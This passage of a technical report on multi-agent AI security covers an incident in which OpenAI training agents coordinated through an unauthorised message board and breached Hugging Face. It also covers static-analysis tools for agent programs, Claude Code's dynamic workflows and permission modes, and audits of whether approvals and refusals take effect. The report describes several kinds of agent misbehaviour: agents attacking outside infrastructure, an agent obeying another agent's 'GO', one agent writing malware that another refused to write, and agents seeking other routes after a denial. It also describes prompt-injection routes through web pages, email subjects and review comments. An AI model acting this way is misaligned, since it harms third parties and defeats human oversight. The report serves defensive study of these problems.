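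The task set was another warning sign, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A reviewer could have removed the unsolved tasks or given agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

### What only monitoring could show

No review could have listed the previously unknown vulnerabilities that agents found during the run, or predicted what they would write to each other. Someone had to watch the run for agents with unrelated tasks working on the same outside target, or for large numbers of writes to a service meant for downloads.

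When monitoring finds a problem, someone also has to decide whether to stop the run. On 27 June, responders had found the message board and could have stopped the run, but the on-call staff saw no need to. A reviewer can settle beforehand which signals should stop a run and who has the authority to stop it. If the agents are supposed to be separate, any message between them would be a reasonable signal.

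### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents had used it. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on 26 August.

OpenAI's new design assumes that any single container or service may fail. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and technical controls block it from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and building tools that use its own models to test the boundaries regularly.

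OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was still developing an escalation plan that includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as one of its triggers. The plan is also meant to make clear who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

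OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents without authority and to stop safely when a task is broken. This training might have helped the agent that accepted "GO", but it relies on the model's judgement, so it can't replace a test of whether the agents are separate.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a different one. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI alone.

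## Finding dependencies in source code before a run: AgentFlow

OpenAI's agents found one another through the permissions of a shared service. Many other links between agents come from source code, and software can search for them before a run using static analysis, which reads a program without executing it. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses static analysis to recover a dependency graph from programs built with agent frameworks.

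### Links that look like settings

With OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer gives an agent an email tool by writing `tools=[send_email]` in the agent's settings. In Python, this only stores a list in an object, and no line of the developer's program calls `send_email`. During the run, the framework gives the model a description of the tool and runs the tool if the model outputs a call to it.

A conventional analyser looks for function calls and for values passed between variables, so it doesn't connect the agent to the email tool. It misses handoffs and shared sessions for the same reason. The setting `handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops_agent)]` creates a conversation handoff, although no line of the program calls `ops_agent`. Two agents that use the same session can read each other's output without any variable passing between them. Analysing the framework's code as well wouldn't help much, because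 the next step can depend on a name that the model produces during the run.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, give a rough idea of how much conventional tools miss. They collected bug reports from 13 agent frameworks and reproduced 135 faulty workflows and their fixes. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, found about 7% of the faults, and a version the team extended to read workflow structure found 17%. The frameworks' own validators found none. The team's tool, APSIS, first turns each program into a graph with separate arrows for data, control, tools and handoffs. It found 84% of the faults and raised false alarms on 8% of the repaired workflows.

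Asking a language model to read the workflow was a poor substitute, because the three models the team tried flagged 49 to 67% of the repaired workflows as well as 77 to 88% of the faulty ones.

The 7% doesn't measure how many links CodeQL can find, because the faults include endless loops and overwritten data as well as broken links. The 84% is probably a little high, since Chen and colleagues designed APSIS after studying 31 reports from the same collection and tested only faults that show up in the graph.

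### Three graphs with the same points

AgentFlow builds three graphs of a program. The nodes in all three are the program's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies. A control policy is anything that restricts an agent or tool, such as a requirement for approval.

The component graph shows which components the developer connected. Its undirected lines join an agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory; a policy to the agent or tool it restricts; and agents to one another where the program links them.

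Arrows in the control-flow graph show where execution may go next. If agent a may pass execution to t, a tool or another agent, the graph contains a → t. If a policy g guards that transfer, the graph contains a → g → t instead.

The data-flow graph shows where information may travel. A prompt can influence an agent, and an agent can send arguments to a tool and receive a result. Agents can send each other messages, and write to or read from a memory store. If agent a₁ writes to store s and agent a₂ reads from it, the graph contains the path a₁ → s → a₂, even if neither agent calls or messages the other.

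To build these graphs, AgentFlow first searches the code for 143 constructs that five frameworks use to define agents and connect them. It then traces each name back to its definition, using an analysis engine that *YASA* (2026) describes. This step matters because a developer may write the approval requirement where the email tool is defined, far from the agent that uses the tool. AgentFlow records what it finds as facts, such as "OpsAgent may call SendEmail", and derives the arrows from them.

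### A research agent and an operations agent

In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks the agents to search for recent updates and email Alice about them. ResearchAgent can search the web and hand the conversation to OpsAgent. OpsAgent can send email, but the email tool always requires approval. Both agents share a session called ResearchMem, which the program saves to a file.

Applying the definitions to this program gives the following arrows:

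| Graph | Arrow | What creates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | ResearchAgent → WebSearch | ResearchAgent's tool list |
| Control | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent | The handoff setting |
| Control | OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail | OpsAgent's tool list and the email tool's approval setting |
| Data | ResearchAgent's instructions → ResearchAgent | ResearchAgent's settings |
| Data | OpsAgent's instructions → OpsAgent | OpsAgent's settings |
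| Data | ResearchAgent → WebSearch | The search query |
| Data | WebSearch → ResearchAgent | The search results |
| Data | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent | The content of the handoff |
| Data | OpsAgent → SendEmail | The email's address and text |
| Data | SendEmail → OpsAgent | The tool's reply |
| Data | ResearchAgent → ResearchMem, and back | The shared session |
| Data | OpsAgent → ResearchMem, and back | The shared session |

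A reviewer can use the table to trace text from a hostile web page. The text reaches ResearchAgent in the search results, then OpsAgent through the handoff or the session, and can end up in the email. Only the approval policy could stop it. The graph shows that the developer attached the policy, but not who approves the email or whether that person gets to read it.

The table also shows that confidential information can leave the company by a route no policy covers. OpsAgent can write the information to the session, and ResearchAgent can read it in a later run and put it into a search query. Someone who thinks of web search only as a way to get information could easily miss this.

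### The prompt-to-tool query by hand

AgentFlow searches the graphs for places where a prompt might influence a sensitive tool. Each finding names a prompt p, an agent a and a tool c, and has to meet three conditions:

1. Data arrows lead from p to a, directly or through other points.
2. Control arrows lead from a to c, directly or through other points.
3. A single data arrow leads from a to c, so that a itself supplies the tool's arguments.

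Suppose SendEmail is on the list of sensitive tools and WebSearch isn't. The first finding comes from OpsAgent's instructions, which meet all three conditions with OpsAgent and SendEmail. The second comes from ResearchAgent's instructions, because they can influence ResearchAgent and, through the handoff or the session, OpsAgent.

ResearchAgent doesn't appear in a finding as the agent that sends the email because it has no data arrow to SendEmail and so fails the third condition. It meets the first two because its instructions reach it and control can pass from it through OpsAgent to SendEmail.

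The approval policy doesn't remove either finding. The second condition requires only that control can reach SendEmail from OpsAgent, and it can, through the policy. A reviewer therefore has to return to the control-flow graph to see which findings have an approval step on the path.

The query starts from prompts and instructions, not from what tools return. It would find the link between OpsAgent and SendEmail but trace it to the developer's instructions rather than to the hostile web page, which is the greater worry. The graph already has the arrows needed to trace the page, so a reviewer could run the same search starting from every tool that fetches outside material.

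Nearly every agent has instructions, so if all instructions counted as sources, the first condition would exclude very little. The number of findings would then depend mostly on which tools are on the sensitive list.

### Results on 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, about 71% of which use LangChain or LangGraph. They then sampled 60 projects, 20 from each of three frameworks. AgentFlow analysed 59 of them and timed out on the other. It recovered a median of 17 points and 28 arrows per project, counting the component graph's lines as arrows. Two earlier tools recovered less. Agent-Wiz recovered a median of 4 points and no arrows. Agentic Radar recovered a median of 2.5 points and 2 arrows, and failed on 29 projects.

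A graph with more arrows isn't necessarily more accurate. Two of the researchers compared AgentFlow's graphs with the source code, but the paper gives no error rate for the arrows. It also reports much larger medians for the full collection, 208 points and 206 arrows, without explaining the difference. The median project in the full collection yielded only 43 facts, which seems too few for a graph with 208 points, so the two sets of figures may measure different things.

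The prompt-to-tool query produced 4,357 findings in 238 projects (4.4% of the collection). The tool could send data externally in 129 of those projects, use files in 74, query a database in 42, and run commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one kind.

The query flagged about 14% of the projects that use OpenAI's kit but only 1% of those that use CrewAI. AgentFlow recognises 48 constructs in OpenAI's kit and 15 in CrewAI, so it may miss more of CrewAI's links, and the lower rate doesn't show that CrewAI is safer.

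Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of the findings and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path from prompt to tool existed, but AgentFlow had overestimated the tool's danger. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. AgentFlow therefore got the path right in 98 of the 100 cases. A reviewer might still want to keep the file-reading findings in which the agent can also send email.

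The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had reported no risks. It had missed a risk in nine of them, usually because developers had written their own wrappers around commands, attached tools at runtime, or built their own orchestration. This 9% applies only to agents of this kind, and isn't the share of all risks that AgentFlow misses. If the collection contains many such agents, the missed risks could outnumber the reported ones.

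### A path is a possibility

An AgentFlow finding means the program permits a path, though the model may never take it. Nobody can tell from the code which step a model will take next, so AgentFlow includes every step the framework allows. Its graph therefore contains more arrows than any single run will use, and probably more than ControlValve's graph, which lists only the calls a particular task should need.

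An unlikely path can still matter, because an attacker may be able to write text that makes the model choose it. But the researchers who audited the findings only read code and didn't attempt any attacks. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLens* that an attacker may be unable to reach a weakness found by static analysis when the agent runs, or a built-in safeguard may block the attack.

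### AgentSecGraph and what surrounds an operation

AgentFlow can show that an agent may call a tool, but not what the code inside the tool does with the agent's input. AgentSecGraph, the tool described in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), starts from that code. It finds each operation that could do harm, such as running a command or deleting a file, and builds a small graph around it. The graph is meant to record where the operation's input comes from, whether that input crosses a trust boundary from a less trusted source, which guards the code contains, and what privileges the operation has.

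Cui illustrates this with three tools that run the same kind of command. The first puts the agent's text straight into the command. The second replaces the text with a fixed value before running anything. The third checks the text against a list of permitted values. AgentFlow's query would probably treat all three alike, because an agent can call each of them and supply its arguments.

AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 projects. It traced an input to 41% of them and found a possible guard for 13%, but it recovered no information about privileges. It also recorded as many trust-boundary crossings as traced inputs, and Cui doesn't treat the crossings as separate evidence. Of the three kinds of information that AgentSecGraph is designed to add, only the information about guards is usable so far, and it shows only that the code contains something like a guard, not that the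 guard works.

In a separate test on nine cases, AgentSecGraph's graphs kept 91% of the relevant security information, compared with 40% for Cui's own simplified dependency graph, which left out guards. The test doesn't show that AgentSecGraph is better than AgentFlow, because AgentFlow does record approval policies that developers declare.

Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. Cui didn't count the other 20 as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on how people use the software. This is a small, hand-picked set, so it can't be compared directly with the 73 out of 100 in AgentFlow's audit, but it shows that a path can work without being a confirmed vulnerability.

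The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and AgentSecGraph mostly traces inputs within a small part of a program. For now, I would use AgentSecGraph to examine the tools that AgentFlow finds an agent can reach.

### Inventories of agent components

Many companies keep a software bill of materials, which lists the packages a program depends on, so they can tell which programs a newly discovered vulnerability affects. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that agents need more than this. The list may show that an agent uses a browser library, but not whether the agent can send outside email without approval or delegate to another agent.

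AgentFlow can produce an agent bill of materials from its component graph. It analysed 98 of 100 sampled projects and listed 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships between them. A scanner from Trusera listed 3,615 entries for the same sample, but no agents or relationships, so its list would be of little use for finding out which agent can send email.

AgentFlow's inventory query follows connections through other agents, so in the example it would list SendEmail under ResearchAgent as well as OpsAgent. This helps reviewers see what ResearchAgent might reach indirectly, but to find out which agent has the tool, they should look only at direct connections.

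There is no agreed format yet for an inventory of an agent's components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes listing model weights, prompts, the initial contents of memory and the permissions of tool servers, but only as a concept. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses CycloneDX, an existing inventory format, to list the skills an agent can load and the permissions they declare. Companies could read such a list with security software they already have.

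An inventory can also go out of date without any change to the program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), written by the developers of the product it describes, warns that editing a tool's description changes an agent's behaviour while the code and version number stay the same. The inventory should therefore include a fingerprint of each description, so that a reviewer can check before a run whether the description has changed.

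### Missing links and endless loops

The prompt-to-tool query finds existing paths, but a workflow can also be unsafe because a path is missing. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is prompted to issue refunds but has no tool to check whether the customer has returned the item. In the invoice workflow, the payer's prompt might say to pay only matched invoices while no data arrow leads from the matcher to the payer. The payer would then have to guess whether an invoice had been matched, or rely on whatever the invoice said.

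APSIS can find some faults of this kind. In one public project, it found a workflow that returned its final revision to the user without sending it to the reviewing agent. This was one of 36 previously unknown bugs that Chen and colleagues found in real projects. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

APSIS also detects loops with no exit. The researchers cite an incident in which such a loop cost $47,000. In their reconstruction, an analysis agent passes its work to a verifying agent, which always sends it back, and the framework accepts the program without reporting a problem.

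An arrow in a dependency graph doesn't give enough detail about shared state. AgentFlow can show that two agents write to the same store, but APSIS also records what the framework does when they write at the same time. In an example from NVIDIA's agent toolkit, several agents summarised parts of a batch in parallel and wrote to a single shared list. Depending on the timing, one summary could overwrite another or the run could stop with an error.

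### What the source code leaves out

AgentFlow works only on Python programs that use one of the five frameworks it supports. It doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code or low-code agent builders such as Dify, though APSIS covers two visual builders, Flowise and Langflow. AgentFlow also works less well when developers invent their own way of connecting agents, and its rules need updating as the frameworks change.

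Source code doesn't contain everything that determines what an agent can do. In the invoice workflow, AgentFlow could show that the payer can call the bank's payment function, but the limits on the account are in the bank's system. If the email tool runs on another company's server, AgentFlow can't analyse its code.

A reviewer should start by checking that every agent in the invoice workflow's design appears in the graph AgentFlow recovers. If the payer is missing, AgentFlow has probably failed to recognise how the developer defined it, and a lack of findings about payments is not evidence that payments are safe. The reviewer can then ask the developer to explain every arrow in the graph that isn't in the design, beginning with any that lead to the payer.

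## Approving a plan that a model wrote: Claude Code's dynamic workflows

Developers usually write an agent program well before anyone runs it, which leaves time to analyse it with a tool like AgentFlow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write such a program after the user describes a task and start it soon afterwards. Anthropic introduced this feature, called dynamic workflows, on 28 May 2026.

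Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner used the feature to translate Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewing agents for each file. They produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days, and the result passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests, though it wasn't yet in production. Nobody could have approved every action in a run of that size, so a person has to approve the plan instead.

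### From a request to a running script

Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes the feature as it stood in late October 2026. Claude writes a JavaScript script for the task, and a separate runtime executes it in the background. The script can start agents, pass results between them, repeat steps and choose between branches. It can't read files or run commands itself, so the agents do that. By default at most 16 agents run at once, and a run can start no more than 1,000 agents.

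Suppose the finance staff in the invoice example have connected Claude Code to their email and ledger. The main part of a script for checking invoices might look like this, where `subjectList` defines the format of the first agent's answer:

```javascript
const inbox = await agent(
  "List the subject lines of this week's supplier emails.",
  { schema: subjectList },
)
const checks = await pipeline(inbox.subjects, subject =>
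  agent(`Find the email "${subject}" and check its invoice against the ledger.`),
)
return checks.filter(Boolean)
```

The first agent lists the emails. The `pipeline` command then starts one agent per email, and the last line returns their answers. Claude receives only that final result.

With ordinary subagents or an agent team, a model makes these decisions during the run.

| | Subagents | Agent team | Dynamic workflow |
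| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what decides the next step | Claude, turn by turn | A lead agent, turn by turn | The script |
| Where intermediate results go | Claude's conversation | A shared task list | The script's variables |
| How agents exchange information | Through Claude, or by message if Claude named them | Direct messages and the task list | Through the script |
| Typical size | A few per turn | A handful | Dozens to hundreds |

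The agents in a workflow may also influence one another in other ways. They can edit the same project files unless the script gives each agent its own copy. Anthropic says that background subagents keep a messaging tool, and its workflow documentation doesn't rule out messages between a workflow's agents. A reviewer who needs the agents to be separate should test whether they are.

On 6 June 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a message from another Claude session no longer has the user's authority, and the receiving session refuses any permission request relayed this way. The change is meant to prevent the kind of mistake made by the agent that accepted "GO" from another agent before attacking Hugging Face.

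### What a "yes" covers

Before a workflow starts, Claude Code may ask the user to confirm it. In the terminal, the prompt lists the planned phases and lets the user run the workflow, cancel it or view the raw script. The user can also open the script in an editor. Someone who presses "yes" without opening the script approves a list of phases without seeing each agent's instructions. In the desktop app, the confirmation shows the workflow's name, its phases and a usage warning, and Anthropic doesn't mention a way to read the script there.

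The session's permission mode determines whether the prompt appears. Manual mode prompts the user before sensitive actions, and "accept edits" mode allows file edits without a prompt. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Bypass mode skips nearly all permission prompts.

| Mode in October 2026 | When the launch prompt appears |
| --- | --- |
| Manual or accept edits | Every run, unless the user has turned the prompt off for that named workflow in that project |
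| Auto | First launch only, and never when the ultracode setting is on |
| Bypass | Never |
| Runs started by a program, with nobody at the keyboard | Never, but permission rules can still block the launch |

In auto mode, Claude Code saves the user's first approval of a workflow in their settings. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?* points out that this approval covers later workflows in any project or session. So a user who once agreed to a small document check has also allowed Claude to launch large scripts it hasn't written yet. The user has consented to use the feature but hasn't authorised the later runs in this report's sense, because the consent sets no purpose or limits for them.

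One-time consent is probably now the usual case. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, unless someone had set a different default.

The option to turn off the prompt for one workflow applies only to workflows that a user runs by name, such as saved ones, and not to a script Claude has just written. But a team can keep saved workflows in a shared project folder, where colleagues can edit them, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether an edit brings the prompt back. If a personal workflow has the same name as one in the project, Claude Code runs the project's version. A reviewer can catch an edited or substituted script by recording a fingerprint of the approved one and comparing it with the file that is about to run.

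Users can request a workflow by typing the keyword "ultracode", which replaced "workflow" on 2 June 2026. Before version 2.1.210, the keyword also worked in code review comments that another system relayed to Claude. A data dependency could therefore become a control dependency, because text that Claude received as data could start a workflow. The keyword now works only in prompts that a person types.

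### Ultracode and the administrator's controls

Ultracode is also a setting that lets Claude decide which tasks need a workflow. One request can then lead to several workflows in a row, perhaps one to study some code, one to change it and one to check the change. In June 2026 the setting lasted for one session, but by October users could make it permanent.

The setting also removes some checks. In auto mode, even the first workflow starts without a prompt, though in manual mode, Claude Code still asks before each one. The setting turns off the warning that Claude Code normally shows when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is likely to use over 1.5 million tokens, the units of text that models process. It also lifts the limit on how many ordinary subagents can run at once.

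*Build an orchestration mode*, Anthropic's guide to building a similar switch with its models, describes the switch as granting "standing consent for multi-agent fan-out", which accurately describes what the user gives up.

Administrators can disable dynamic workflows for a whole organisation with the managed setting `disableWorkflows` or on an admin page. In June, PromptArmor also described a switch for individual roles. Workflows already running when the feature is disabled will continue. No managed setting blocks ultracode alone, and capping Claude's effort level doesn't turn it off. An organisation that wants to allow workflows but require a prompt before each run could disable auto mode, but it would also have to keep people out of bypass mode. That may be hard, since Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

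### The restricted mode that subagents didn't use

In the June 2026 version of *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Anthropic wrote that a workflow's subagents "always run in acceptEdits mode", whatever the session's mode. They could edit files without approval, but might still need approval for other sensitive actions unless the user had allowed them in advance.

PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reported that month that the documentation was wrong. PromptArmor, a security vendor that sells monitoring of AI suppliers, tested Claude Code version 2.1.168 and found that the subagents inherited the session's mode. In a bypass session, they could run shell commands, contact outside services and edit files outside the project without the approvals the documentation described. In an auto session, those actions depended on the classifier. PromptArmor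 didn't publish a detailed record of its tests, but Anthropic's later documentation matches its finding.

The error made the subagents more powerful than promised only in some modes. If they also inherited manual mode, they would have asked before editing files, which is stricter than Anthropic described. The danger was greatest for organisations that used auto or bypass mode and had approved the feature because of the promised restriction.

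By October, Anthropic had replaced the passage with a reference to its general rules for subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November, a subagent inherits the main conversation's mode by default. If that mode is auto, accept edits or bypass, it overrides any mode in the subagent's own definition, so a developer can't make one subagent stricter that way. PromptArmor's posts include no reply from Anthropic. It is unclear when or why Anthropic changed the passage, or whether the software ever worked as first described. The documentation now matches what PromptArmor observed, but it no longer includes the restriction that organisations may have relied on.

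A reviewer can check the effective permissions by running a workflow with one agent in the mode planned for the real run. The agent should try something harmless that ought to need approval, such as creating an empty file outside the project. The test is worth repeating after updates, because the modes change. On 2 June, for example, Anthropic made accept edits mode require approval for changes to certain configuration files that can cause code to run. Since 4 June, administrators have been able to restrict Claude Code to a range of approved versions, which helps keep a test result valid. Since 30 October, a separate setting has blocked the file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every mode.

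PromptArmor also warns that hostile text in the main conversation might lead Claude to write a harmful workflow, and that the classifier that checks the subagents' actions might not receive that text. It doesn't demonstrate such an attack. Anthropic has since documented a partial defence. In auto mode, Claude Code marks the instructions in a script as text that the script produced, so the classifier doesn't count them as a request from the user. The classifier may still lack the context that led Claude to write the script.

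### What a reviewer can learn from the script

The invoice script shows the order of the steps and the loop over the emails. It also shows that a failed agent's answer is empty and that the last line removes empty answers. If an agent failed, the finance staff would therefore get a list that looks complete but omits an invoice. Anthropic's own short example ends the same way. A better script would report which emails it couldn't check.

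The second fault is that the script inserts each email's subject line into an agent's instructions. The sender writes the subject line, so an outsider can write part of the instructions. This is the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues described. The script could use a message number from the mail server instead.

The script doesn't show how many agents will run, because that depends on the first agent's answer. If it lists 40 emails, 41 agents would run. The reviewer can find the upper limit or first try the workflow on a small part of the task, as Anthropic suggests for estimating cost. The workflow's agents may also start agents of their own, which wouldn't appear in the script. Claude Code has allowed subagents to do this since 10 June, and the reviewer should check whether the workflow's agents can too.

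The script also doesn't show what the emails contain or what an agent will conclude from them. It shows any model that Claude chose for a particular stage, which matters because Wang and Mannby found that weaker models passed on more forged information. But if the organisation doesn't permit that model, Claude Code substitutes another.

Most importantly, nothing in this script limits what the agents can do. Subagents inherit most of the main conversation's tools by default, including connections to outside services. If the session is connected to the bank, an agent assigned to check an invoice might be able to pay it. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends barring agents that read untrusted public content from high-privilege actions and leaving those actions to other agents. To enforce this, the reviewer has to check which tools each agent gets. The Agentic Principal Chain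 would narrow the session's authority for each role instead of letting subagents inherit it.

One call in the script can also lead to several attempts. If an agent produces no output for long enough, Claude Code restarts it up to five times. Each new attempt starts without a record of the previous one, but any file changes from the previous attempt remain. An agent that sent a payment just before stalling could send it again. Relaunching a stopped run carries a similar risk. If the second of four agents failed, Claude Code reruns it and every agent that started later, including those that had finished. The bank or the payment tool therefore needs its own way to detect a repeated payment.

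### The case for putting the plan in code

Despite these gaps, a script gives a reviewer more to inspect than a conversation does. When Claude directs subagents turn by turn, the reviewer has no complete list of steps to check beforehand. A workflow leaves a file that people can read, edit, compare with an earlier version and run again. The runtime blocks random numbers and the current time inside the script so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to agents. The results can still differ, because models can respond differently to the same prompt and the material they read may have changed.

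Anthropic's main argument for workflows is that they improve the quality of Claude's work. *A harness for every task* describes Claude stopping after 35 of 50 items in a security review, favouring its own findings when asked to judge them, and losing instructions such as "don't do X" as a long conversation gets summarised. Separate agents with narrow tasks should help with all of these, and a loop in code won't skip the last 15 items. But the post offers only examples and experience, with no controlled comparison between workflows and ordinary subagents.

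The script also has a security benefit. Once it is running, a hostile invoice can't add a step to it, as with CaMeL's fixed plans, but the invoice can still affect which branch runs. If the agent reading the invoice can already run commands, an attacker could use that access without adding a step.

People may also examine plans more carefully than individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. These figures aren't direct evidence about workflow scripts, and people may reject plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. Still, the figures are a reason to make the launch prompt readable and to consider it a drawback that auto mode shows the prompt only once.

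For work that moves money, I would review a script Claude has written and save it for reuse instead of accepting a new one each week. Users can't give a workflow new input while it runs, so Anthropic advises splitting the work into separate workflows when somebody must sign off between stages. The first could check the invoices and the second could pay them. But with ultracode on in auto mode, Claude could start the second workflow without asking, so the company should keep the payment tool out of the session until somebody has approved the list of invoices.

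## Whether an approval or a refusal takes effect: audits of agent software

Withholding the payment tool from a session until someone approves the invoices helps only if the software acts on that decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines three places where an approval or refusal might fail to take effect: the model that chooses the next call, the framework that pauses and resumes the run, and the workflow that takes different branches for approval and refusal.

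These audits test the software against two requirements. It must complete approved work before the test ends, provided the work is still authorised and possible. It must not carry out refused work at all, and an effect that the agent later reverses still counts as a breach. If the finance manager approves one payment and rejects another, the software must make only the first.

An audit that checks only whether refused actions are prevented, or only whether approved actions are completed, can make useless software look perfect. On one team's 100 retail cases, a program that did nothing prevented every refused action but completed no approved ones, and a program that did everything had the opposite result.

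### Approved work that never happened

The retail cases simulate customer service tasks such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. Deng and colleagues gave each case to GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each case twice from the same business records, once with an approval and once with a rejection, then checked the records instead of asking a language model to judge the result.

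No refused action took place after any of the 300 rejections, but the models failed to finish the approved work in 7 of the 300 approvals. In most of the seven, the model asked again about something the person had already approved. At least one of those questions was reasonable, because an exchange turned out to involve a price difference. In another case, the model confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. The model received the decision each time but didn't keep an accurate list of what it still had to do. In 3,300 further runs with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%.

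The next two failures happened after the model had made the correct call. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can ask for several confirmations at once. In three tasks, a model proposed two cancellations and the person approved both. When both approvals came back in one reply, ADK carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models. When they came back in separate replies, it carried out both. ADK had therefore received both approvals but failed to match one of them to the call waiting for it.

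CrewAI lost approved work when it restored a paused run. Suppose the matcher and a fraud check run side by side, and the run pauses for the finance manager's approval. CrewAI could save the approval and the finished fraud check but lose the record that the approved step was still waiting, so it might never return to that step after resuming. It left 336 of 672 approved actions undone. It correctly carried out none of the 672 rejected actions, so testing only rejections would not have revealed the fault. After the team repaired the code that tracks waiting steps, CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions.

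Whether an unfinished approval is the safer kind of failure depends on the task. If the approved action is to cancel a fraudulent payment, losing the approval lets the payment go through.

### Refusals that stopped nothing

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows by connecting blocks in a diagram, and many people publish their diagrams for others to copy. Deng and colleagues ran 59 of these public workflows with a "yes" and then with a "no", intercepting the outside services so that nothing real happened. In four of them, the protected action went ahead after a rejection.

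Three of the four never checked what the person had answered, so any answer, even a "no", triggered the action. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved" into a record, so any later step that relied on the record would have read the wrong decision. Changing "Approved" to "Pending" fixed it.

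All four passed a check that an approval step existed in the source. AgentFlow's graphs have the same limitation as that check, since they can show an approval policy on a path but not whether a refusal blocks the action. To find that out, a reviewer has to reject an action and see whether it still runs.

Even a refusal that works may block only one route to an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after someone denies a permission request. In the Cornell Tech experiments, one agent even wrote the malicious program that another had refused to write.

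None of these figures is a failure rate for agent software in general. The retail cases deliberately focus on risky situations. The CrewAI figure comes from 42 proposals that the team repeated under different conditions, and the result of exactly half probably reflects the mix of conditions. For n8n, the team started with 5,606 public workflows, of which 267 had a built-in wait. It picked 100 whose approval paths it could interpret, then excluded 41 that it couldn't run to the end or compare fairly. The results show that these failures exist and can be reproduced, but Deng and colleagues state that they don't estimate how common the failures are.

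### EffectMatch: an approval for one exact result

Software can also act on an approval that is no longer valid. In tests of another framework, Agno, Deng and colleagues had somebody approve a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but Agno still made the transfer in all four such runs with each model. In a second test, the person cancelled one transfer and approved a different one. Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the cancellation message.

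EffectMatch, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Approved Actions*, is designed to prevent this. It treats an approval as permission for one stated result, in one situation, once. For a change to a database, it works as follows:

1. The application writes a manifest of the intended result. It states which records may change, how, and what must stay the same. A person or a policy confirms the manifest, and the agent can't write it.
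2. The software binds the approval to that content, its source, the current state of the records, the revision of the plan, an expiry time and one particular execution.
3. Before the first effect, the software checks that all of this still holds and marks the approval as used. A crash afterwards doesn't make it usable again.
4. The software checks that it can observe or block every route by which the operation could leave a lasting change. It then makes the change in a database transaction that it can still undo.
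5. It compares the actual changes with the approved ones. If they match, it rechecks the conditions and commits the transaction, and if they don't, it undoes everything.
6. It saves the outcome, and any step that depends on this one has to read that record before starting.

In the researchers' example, the application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. The database contains a trigger, a small program that runs automatically, and it also adds a notification. If A is the approved set of changes and E the actual one, then

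A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification about 4711}

E does not equal A, so the software undoes both changes, even though the database reported success. Each change counts separately, so two identical payments wouldn't match an approval for one.

We can apply the same rules to the payer in the invoice workflow. Suppose the finance manager approves a payment of £8,400 for invoice 4711 to the account in the supplier's record. The approval is given under revision 3 of the plan and expires at 5 p.m.

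| What happens after the approval | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| A clerk changes the supplier's bank account in the ledger | Refuses the payment, because the records no longer match the state the manager approved |
| The orchestrator moves to revision 4 of the plan | Refuses the payment until somebody approves it under the new plan |
| The payer doesn't reach the payment until 6 p.m. | Refuses the payment, because the approval has expired |
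| The payer sends the payment, the bank's reply gets lost, and the payer tries again | Refuses the second attempt, because the first used up the approval, and holds back the report writer until somebody finds out whether the money went |

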